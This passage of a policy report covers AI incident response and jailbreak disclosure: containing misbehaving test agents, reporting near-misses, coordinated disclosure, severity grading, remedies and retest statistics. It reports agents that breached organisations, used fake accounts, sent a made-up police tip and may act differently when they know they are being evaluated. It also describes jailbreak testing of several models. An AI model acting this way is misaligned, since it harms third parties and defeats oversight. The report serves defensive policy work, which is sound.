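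During the response phase, staff need to stop the agents and preserve the evidence, and these aims can conflict. The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials they obtained. Staff should keep the model weights, the test environment and logs of what the agents did and tried to do, as far as the investigation needs them. Good logs are essential because a model may behave differently when investigators repeat the run. Participants at a NIST workshop in May raised this problem and warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

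This is the strongest part of UK AISI's account. Besides ending the runs within an hour, UK AISI isolated the relevant machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. The agencies recommend checking the evidence with models from a different family than the one under investigation, but in its summary UK AISI doesn't name any models used for its automated scans of the transcripts. It also doesn't say whether anyone preserved the exact version of Mythos 5. A tester that doesn't hold the weights has to ask the developer to preserve them, preferably in the access agreement.

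Recovery means showing that containment works before the agents start again. The agencies ask operators to rebuild from verified copies, check every control, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone should also document the decision to restart and the risk that remains. If the incident happened during training, a developer who simply penalises whatever the monitor caught may teach the model to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that don't make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

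UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made these changes by 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Its August summary did not set out a test that the new controls had to pass. One sensible test would be to replay the July transcripts and check that live monitoring raises an alarm at the first message to a stranger.

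Better behavior from a newer model is weaker evidence that it is safe to restart testing. UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). The improvement might disappear in a more realistic test if awareness explains it. Containment therefore has to be strong enough for a model that behaves as Mythos 5 did.

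The last three practices cover reporting. The operator should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including third parties who weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. It must also file any legally required reports, for instance to CISA or law enforcement. The agencies also ask it to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agents did without authorisation and why. According to The Vanguard USA, the public should get details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

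Victims benefit most from early notice. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar, so the companies Gemini breached in May may have deleted their evidence by the time Google confirmed the breach. It also took 72 days for anyone to detect that one of Anthropic's models had sent a made-up tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Testers who suspect a breach should therefore warn the affected organisation at once and ask it to keep its logs, even if they can't yet explain what happened.

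UK AISI handled its response fairly well. After alerting GitHub, it helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. It also contacted other affected parties and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. The summary doesn't say when UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI, or whether it informed the police or a regulator.

### Should reporting near-misses be compulsory?

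The main objection to voluntary reporting is that nobody outside can tell how much goes unreported. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting is voluntary. He called this "a big problem" and wants mandatory reporting of incidents and containment failures. Mitiga's executive counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, and puts the likely number at more than 80. The larger figure is his own tally, so it is weak evidence of how many cases remain hidden.

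The objection is stronger for near-misses than for incidents. A victim may notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, although two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not. A near-miss has no victim, so outsiders learn of it only if the tester looks for it and reports it. Some organisations do report near-misses, including METR, which published accounts of two attempts by outsiders to get into its own systems. It considered these near-misses even though it believed no sensitive information had been exposed. They were ordinary attacks by people, but reporting near-misses involving agents just as openly would help other testers fix weaknesses before an agent exploits them.

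The counterargument is that compulsory reporting can make companies less candid. If a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, a company has reason to describe an event as too minor to count as "significant". It also has reason not to search its old logs, which is how Anthropic found its three cases. Even under the voluntary practices, the National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. That is prudent for the company, but it could keep the most useful part of an investigation from other testers.

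This is a good reason to treat near-misses differently, but not to let testers decide whether to report serious incidents. If an agent has reached a real organisation, that organisation needs to know, even if required reporting makes testers less candid. In US aviation, operators must report accidents to the federal investigator, while NASA runs a voluntary reporting scheme for near-misses and unsafe conditions and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar scheme for AI testing could protect organisations that report near-misses in good faith, alongside a law requiring them to report actual breaches.

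Developers' candour also depends on who receives their reports. The NSA is one of the two bodies the practices name for voluntary reports, and it also decides which models are covered under Executive Order 14409. A developer might hesitate to tell the NSA about an embarrassing near-miss while the agency is judging its next model. Developers would probably report more frankly to an office with no say over releases.

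Britain is moving towards compulsory incident reporting. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If the law requires near-miss reports, it should also limit how regulators and courts can use them against the organisations that submit them.

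## Reporting a flaw to the developer

A tester who finds a way past a model's safeguards has to tell the people who can fix it without helping anyone who would misuse it. Security researchers and software companies developed a procedure for this decades ago, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the developer has an agreed period to fix it, and then one or both of them publish. Most of this procedure also applies to AI, but some of it relies on features of ordinary software that models lack.

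### How it works for software

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports, answers the people who send them and publishes advisories for users. A second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work inside the company. Staff reproduce the fault and look for its cause and for other products that share it. They then develop, test and release a remedy, and watch for problems afterwards.

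If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can work with all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). It contacts the affected vendors, arranges an embargo (a period in which nobody publishes the flaw) and issues an advisory once there are fixes. It usually publishes within 45 days of the first report, even if there is no patch, so a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring it.

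A case from October 2026 shows why the embargo matters. IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era* reports that OpenAI's AI had found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and that the news leaked the day before the planned announcement. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to a post by its chief executive quoted in ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026). The leak did some damage, but the announcement set off far more attacks, to which every site that had not yet installed the patch was exposed.

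Developers of closed models run them on their own servers, so they can change a model for every customer at once. Users of open models, like users of PHP, each have to replace their own copy.

### What changes when the product is a model

A software bug usually appears every time under the right conditions, but a technique that exploits a flaw in a model may work in only some attempts. If a technique works 30% of the time and an engineer at the developer tries it three times, there is a 34% chance that all three attempts fail (0.7³). The engineer may then close a valid report.

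The same jailbreak technique often works on several developers' models, even though the models share no code. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than one vendor's bug. "Universal" can mean that a jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request or that it works on many models, so a report should state which the tester has shown.

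A flaw in a model may also have no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter or restrict access, but a slightly different prompt may still work. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to deal with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims could be true of different flaws. But Google's argument is a weak reason to turn reports away, since a developer that can't yet fix a flaw can still watch for people using it.

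A flaw report can be dangerous because it may contain both a working technique for exploiting the flaw and the model's harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon. Fixing the model makes the technique useless, but the instructions remain as dangerous as before. Testers should therefore put the technique and the output in a separate encrypted annex, some of which should never be published.

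### Who may report, and through what channel

Anyone should be able to report a flaw, but many AI vendors provide no way to do so. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both rely on bounty programmes, which pay for findings. A researcher has to win a place, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on an unpublished rubric. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted guidance on building a chemical weapon, to the safety address of xAI (now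 SpaceXAI). He received only an automated reply, so he couldn't tell whether anyone had read the warning. This is one researcher's experience, and he is campaigning for a different system.

In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considered how far ordinary security practice could help. They thought the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reports that they also suggested principles for bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing partly on UK AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest. A developer needs both kinds of programme, because it can reasonably choose whom to invite and pay but also needs an open channel for everyone else.

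An open channel attracts a lot of poor reports. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for companies, received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). It now checks reporters' identities and uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. One cryptocurrency project makes researchers destroy a small sum for every report they want considered for a bounty. That would be a bad rule for safeguard flaws because it would deter people who expect no reward. Closing reports automatically is also risky because two reports with similar outputs may describe different techniques.

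Identity checks may put off people who fear legal trouble. The platform can reduce this problem by verifying a reporter and withholding the name from the developer. An encrypted web form or a published encryption key is enough for the reporting channel. The "thumbs-down" button in a chat product is inadequate because the user can't describe a method there or get an acknowledgement. A developer should acknowledge a report within one working day, with a case number and the name of someone who will handle it.

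### What the report contains

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. People reporting flaws want short forms, while those who receive the reports want more detail. The paper's own reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and shows the others, up to 30 in all, only when relevant. The tool grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants called for standardised reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. An earlier paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), came out of the same workshop.

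Most reporting forms record only the model's name, and developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need more detail. One model may come in several versions and modes, and customers may use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A filter might be active on one route and missing on another. The developer needs the version, the mode, the access route and, because laws differ, the user's location. A government tester should also state which safeguards were on.

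The reporter should also name the policy that the model's behaviour violates. FLARE-AI defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy, so if the report names no policy, the reporter and developer may disagree about whether there is a flaw. For the success rate, the developer needs the number of attempts, the number of successes and the rule for deciding what counts as a success. Making the same requests without the technique also helps. If the model complies just as often, the technique makes no difference and the safeguard is weak.

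The reporter can attach transcripts with times and request identifiers, which let the developer find the same conversations in its own logs. Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because possessing or sending it can be a crime whatever the reason. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI's first step includes a question about such material and directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting it.

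### Grading severity

Security teams rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a published formula. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes how Anthropic proposed an equivalent for jailbreaks on 30 June 2026, when it put its Fable 5 model back on sale after the export-control suspension. According to Quartz (2026), the suspension had led the company to conclude that the industry had no consistent way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

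Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale goes from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders add up scores on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If this is zero, the grade is zero.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which the same technique works.
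- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total score sets a minimum level. Graders may raise it, for instance if no fix is expected soon or the flaw is worse in combination with another, but they may not lower it. This partly protects against a developer that wants to play a flaw down, though the developer can still give low scores on the axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want published rubrics and a way to appeal to an independent expert.

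Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have been serious, but today any scanner can find it, so the gain would be zero. Graders should therefore date each grade and list the tools they used for comparison, which should not include other jailbroken models. Otherwise, a technique that worked on every model would seem to add nothing, because an attacker could get the same help from another jailbroken model.

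The rule for discoverability would also be better if it were based on how hard a technique is to find again. Currently, a technique can score zero if it would take months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Government testers nearly always keep their findings confidential, so their reports could get low scores even for techniques that a stranger might find in an afternoon.

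The scale has no separate axis for the success rate, so the report has to state it alongside the grade. The scale also covers only hacking. A testing body can use the same four axes for biology or chemistry, but would need specialists in those fields to set the scores.

### Triage, sharing and publication

In triage, the developer reproduces the flaw, settles on a grade and assigns someone to fix it. It should answer "could not reproduce" only if it has tried enough times that the flaw would probably have appeared at the reported rate. If the two sides disagree about the grade, they should record both grades and work to the earlier deadline until an independent expert decides.

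At present, the reporter usually also has to tell the other developers whose models may be affected. Filling in the forms to inform a dozen organisations can take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). FLARE-AI should eventually send one report to all of them, but when it launched in July 2026 it was still a demonstration and could deliver to only a few organisations. One of its routes sends reports to CERT/CC, whose staff can review them, arrange disclosure among the affected companies and issue a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.

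Non-disclosure agreements can restrict whom a researcher tells about a flaw. The terms of Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbid participants to disclose even resolved flaws outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers report to other vendors, but it pays nothing.

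Each extra recipient could leak the details, so it makes sense to share them in stages. Other developers can first get a short notice giving the flaw's type and severity. Those that confirm a secure contact and have a model that is probably affected can then get the method.

An embargo needs an end date from the start. Software researchers have traditionally accepted embargoes of a few months. For a model, the length should depend on how dangerous the flaw is and whether the developer can limit the harm in the meantime. The parties should be able to extend the embargo once for a stated reason, and should end it early if attackers are already using the technique. If the model is unreleased, the launch date matters more than the publication date, and the developer should reply before the launch.

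The published notice can give the affected versions, the severity, the success rate and the date of the fix, without the prompts or outputs. Companies that have built products on the model need this information even if the developer has missed its deadline. If an unfixed flaw could help someone make a biological weapon, though, even a brief notice may help attackers find it. In that case, the parties should inform governments and the other developers, and set a date to reconsider publishing the notice.

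### Legal protection for testers

A tester who checks safeguards usually breaks the developer's terms of use, because the test involves asking the model for things the terms forbid. A safe harbour is a developer's public promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Many developers already make this promise to security researchers, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the developer's security research programme excludes them.

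A usable safe harbour explicitly covers safeguard testing. In return, testers should stay within their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop once they have enough evidence, report promptly and keep harmful output private. It binds only the developer that offers it, so it can't prevent a prosecution or authorise tests on anyone else's computers. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A tester who only types prompts is unlikely to be prosecuted, but the risk is higher if the tester's agent enters someone else's system.

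Legal risk also gives developers a reason to leave a report unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. Legislators could weaken that incentive by making an ignored report count more heavily against a company than one it handled properly.

### How a government tester's route differs

A government tester usually has a contract or other agreement with the developer and knows its engineers. UK AISI works directly with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models without refusals, along with the reasoning of its safety monitor. A government tester with this access can often tell the developer which safeguard failed, while an outsider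 sees only that the model answered. The engineers can sometimes respond very quickly. For example, OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix two flaws that CAISI had found.

The agreement takes the place of a safe harbour, but it can also restrict what the tester may do with a finding. The nondisclosure terms for covered models under section 3 of the executive order are unpublished, so the public can't tell whether the NSA, after finding a flaw in one company's model, may warn another company whose model is probably affected. An access agreement should expressly allow such warnings and name the people who receive reports.

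If the task that exposed a flaw is classified, most of the engineers who could fix the flaw are not allowed to see the task. The testers can look for an unclassified request that makes the same safeguard fail and report that instead. If they can't find one, the developer needs a few staff with security clearances.

An intelligence agency might also prefer to keep a flaw for its own use. US policy on software vulnerabilities holds that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, which allows for exceptions. There should be no exceptions for models that companies submit voluntarily, because developers would stop submitting them if they suspected that the government was keeping flaws from them.

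Because the two sides know each other, a tester may phone the developer with a first warning of a flaw, but should still send the full written report. Without it, nobody can later check what the developer knew and when.

### The clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

Section 2(d) of the executive order set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, including the large numbers that AI now finds. Despite its name, it is not for flaws in the models themselves. A bug that a model finds in a bank's payment system should go to the clearinghouse, but a jailbreak that gets the model to write an attack on that system should go to the model's developer. A bug in the software around a model, such as the server it runs on, could reasonably go to both.

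The order gave officials 30 days to form the clearinghouse. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, six weeks after the order, under the name Gold Eagle. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) described how it should work. Participants coordinate their scanning so that they don't all look for the same bugs, someone validates each finding, and engineers from industry and government decide what to fix first and fix it.

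Participation is voluntary. Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that voluntary participation would put the banking system and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that Trump's AI order struck a good balance between innovation and safety. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes.

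There is little evidence so far of how well Gold Eagle works. The White House said at the launch that it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no figures and declined to name the companies involved. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle in the Treasury, while SC Media reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted that it was also unclear how companies would join and how officials would protect sensitive reports. A month later, experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

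The PHP flaw in October was the kind of vulnerability the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to handle, but CISA responded with a tool it already had. On 26 October it added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. To show that Gold Eagle adds something, officials would need to publish how many vulnerabilities it has received, how many were duplicates and how long the fixes took.

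### An invented example: 12 failures in 40 attempts

This example is invented. A government institute is testing Larch 2, a model Developer A has already released. The developer's policy forbids the model to write working attack code for known software flaws, but a certain technique sometimes makes it do so. The institute makes eight different requests, five times each, and the model complies in 12 of the 40 attempts. The institute sends this report.

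| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and contact | GT-2027-014; a named engineer at the institute, and a deputy |
| Dates | Tests 22–24 February 2027; report 1 March 2027 |
| Model | Larch 2, version of 15 February 2027, extended reasoning on |
| Access | Programming interface, ordinary paid account, used from the institute's own country |
| Safeguards | All on, as for any customer |
| Policy violated | Developer A's ban on writing working attack code |
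| Conditions | Eight requests, five attempts each, a new conversation every time, default settings |
| Success rate | 12 of 40, or 30% (95% interval 18–45%); at least one success on five of the eight requests |
| Comparison | The same requests without the technique: 0 of 40 |
| Counting rule | A success is code that worked when two specialists ran it on an isolated machine |
| Other models | Developer B's model: 4 of 40. Developer C's model: 0 of 40 |
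| Known misuse | None found |
| Severity | High (9 points out of 16) |
| Evidence | Transcripts, times and request identifiers; method and code in an encrypted annex |
| Handling | Developer A's safeguards team only; summary due for publication on 30 April 2027 |

The interval treats the 40 attempts as independent, but repeated attempts at the same request probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Developer A should try each request at least twice to reproduce the flaw. If the true average rate were only 18%, the chance of 16 straight failures would be about 4%.

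The institute scores each of Anthropic's four axes from 0 to 4 and applies its own bands to the total: 1–4 is low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16 critical. Capability gain gets 2 points because the code saves a competent attacker some time, but public tools do part of the same work. Breadth gets 2 because the technique succeeded on five of the eight requests. Ease of weaponisation gets 3 because the technique takes little skill to use. Discoverability gets 2 because the technique isn't public, but the testers found it in two days.

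Developer A argues that discoverability should be 0 because the institute is keeping the technique confidential. That would lower the total to 7 and the grade to medium. The institute stands by its score because somebody else could also find the technique in two days. The parties record both grades and follow the dates set for a high grade.

| Date in 2027 | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The institute sends the report to Developer A |
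| 2 March | Developer A acknowledges it and names an engineer |
| 4 March | Developer A reports whether it has reproduced the flaw and gives its own grade |
| 5 March | The institute sends Developer B a full report and Developer C a short notice |
| 8 March | Developer A limits the harm, for example with a temporary filter, or explains why it can't |
| 31 March | Developers A and B have fixes ready for the institute to retest |
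| 30 April | The institute publishes a summary without the method |

Developer C gets a notice even though the technique never worked on its model, because 40 failed attempts in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%. If the technique becomes public before 30 April, the institute will publish its summary at once. If a fix fails the retest, the parties may extend the embargo once, by up to 30 days, and must give the reason in writing.

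## Fixing a flaw and checking the fix

After reproducing a flaw, a developer has to choose a fix, and somebody has to check that the fix works. Developers have published a fair amount about their fixes but much less about the checks.

### The remedies

| Remedy | Typical speed | Main cost | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Hours to days | Engineers' time | Usually small, though a patch can break another feature |
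| New or stricter filter | Days to weeks | Examples of the attack, training, extra computing on every request | Blocks harmless requests |
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Computing time and a new round of tests | Changes behaviour that had nothing to do with the flaw |
| Removing a tool | Hours | A lost feature | Honest users lose the tool too |
| Limiting who has access | Days to weeks | Identity checks and lost sales | Shuts out legitimate users who can't prove who they are |
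| Delaying release | Immediate | Lost revenue | Buys time but fixes nothing |
| Accepting the risk, with reasons | Immediate | None at first | The flaw remains |

The speeds are rough guides. A patch suits a flaw in the ordinary software around a model. For a jailbreak, developers usually start with a filter because they can add one without changing the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic addressed a flaw in Fable 5 that had let Amazon researchers make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The researchers' report led to the June export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because much weaker models could produce the same results. The company trained a new filter anyway, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The filter also flags more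 harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

That side effect can be large because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests are harmful, and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It then blocks about 5,000 harmless requests to stop at most 100 harmful ones. A stricter setting that raises the error rate to 1% blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests, even if it stops few additional harmful ones. Developers can soften the effect by sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, or by loosening the filter later. By September, Anthropic had adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards so that they produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

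Retraining has less predictable side effects. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the training data to improve the model's judgement about which biology questions to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that the largest version, Sol, wrongly refused 1.1% of a set of harmless questions, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But the rate of unsafe answers to the most dangerous questions rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. These tests were run without the model's filters, which might catch some of those answers.

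OpenAI also restricts some security work to defenders whose identity it has verified. This lets a developer keep a strict filter for the general public without stopping all legitimate work, but someone who steals or misuses a verified account can get more help from the model.

Accepting a risk can be reasonable, for instance if a jailbreak yields nothing that a search engine wouldn't. The developer should record the reason, who accepted the risk and a date for reviewing it, so that others can later tell that the flaw was left in place deliberately and not overlooked.

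### Who decides

A government tester can propose a remedy, but the developer normally chooses it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. NIST describes the product improvements that come out of CAISI's agreements as voluntary. In July 2026 the AI news site Transformer wrote in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Governments have occasionally held back a model by other means, but testers don't make those decisions.

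The tester's best tool is therefore a written exchange in which it states what a fix has to achieve, such as new versions of the attack succeeding less than 1% of the time, and the developer replies with the remedy it chose and why. It is better for the tester not to design the remedy in detail, because it would then be checking its own work.

Advice is most useful before release, when it is still easy to remove a tool or delay the launch. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

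### The cases from 2025

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software for its user, and found two security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the chain worked about half the time.

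OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day but doesn't describe a retest. Even a short retest would have been informative. If the attack that chained them together still worked half the time, the probability of ten failures in a row would be only about 0.1%. But fixing any one of the flaws would be enough to stop the attack, so the retest should also have checked each flaw separately. CAISI had already learned that a flaw that looks useless alone may be dangerous when combined with others.

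UK AISI's work with OpenAI was slower. From May to August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. Some of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without any moderation.

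OpenAI doesn't report how long these flaws took to fix, or the success rates before and after the fixes. It does report UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Those flags would probably have gotten an ordinary attacker banned before finishing, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers.

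CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic patched weaknesses to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised harmful requests. The testing also found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure the whole safeguard system, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. Anthropic was still using another to improve its safeguards when it published the account. The account omits fix times, retest results and which institute found each flaw.

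The government accounts add very little to the companies' own. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the companies made concrete security improvements as a result of the testing, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. The AI Security Institute did the same. Both institutes endorsed the general story but left the companies to describe the flaws and fixes.

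### Government finds in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The 2026 cards contain more about what government testers broke, and the results are less flattering.

UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so there was no independent result for the safeguards that customers got.

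UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every one, often within hours. Some enabled long agent tasks such as developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reports that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, and that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's system card doesn't report how long each fix took or how well the fixed version resisted the old attacks.

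UK AISI received the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and found a jailbreak within a few hours. It worked for single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of malicious work as an agent, but not to complete a long task reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI was still testing when the model came out, and it describes no fix for this jailbreak. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far all seemed minor and very unlikely to cause harm. UK AISI's jailbreak doesn't seem to fit that description, and the company's post doesn't discuss it.

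Transformer claimed that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is right for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI credits UK AISI with jailbreaks in every round, though it doesn't say how many, and never mentions CAISI. Transformer also seems right about who gets credit in Anthropic's card, which has four sections on UK AISI's tests and none on CAISI's. But "multiple" slightly overstates the findings there, because the safeguards section describes one line of attack that UK AISI extended.

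Transformer suggests that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. The cards can't show that, because they record only what a developer chose to credit. CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards, both before and after the June fix. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but there is no published CAISI report to check this against. The card for the previous OpenAI model (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*) also has a section on CAISI's cyber evaluations. CAISI can test in classified settings, where findings may never reach a public card, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, so UK AISI may well find more, but those figures don't show that it does.

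### Retesting: the example continued

In the invented example, a government institute gets Larch 2 to write forbidden attack code in 12 of 40 attempts. On 31 March 2027, Developer A delivers a new filter. The institute repeats the original test and gets attack code in 0 of 40 attempts.

The filter has clearly done something. If the technique still worked 30% of the time, the chance of 40 straight failures would be 0.7^40, or less than one in a million. But the result doesn't show that the flaw is gone. After n attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is the value u for which (1 − u)^n = 0.05, which gives

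u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 40 attempts, u is about 7%. An attacker with a 7% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

| To show that the true rate is below | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One success raises the number of attempts needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473. Even 299 attempts, which cost little for short written requests, would cost about $50,000 at the median price on a cyber range like Zero Energy. They would also take more than six months if the testers ran them one after another. Testers of long tasks may have to accept a weaker bound and disclose it.

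An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 39% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. If the developer bans an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 10% per account. The acceptable success rate therefore depends on how well the developer detects failed attempts and how easily a banned attacker can open another account.

### Why varied attempts matter more

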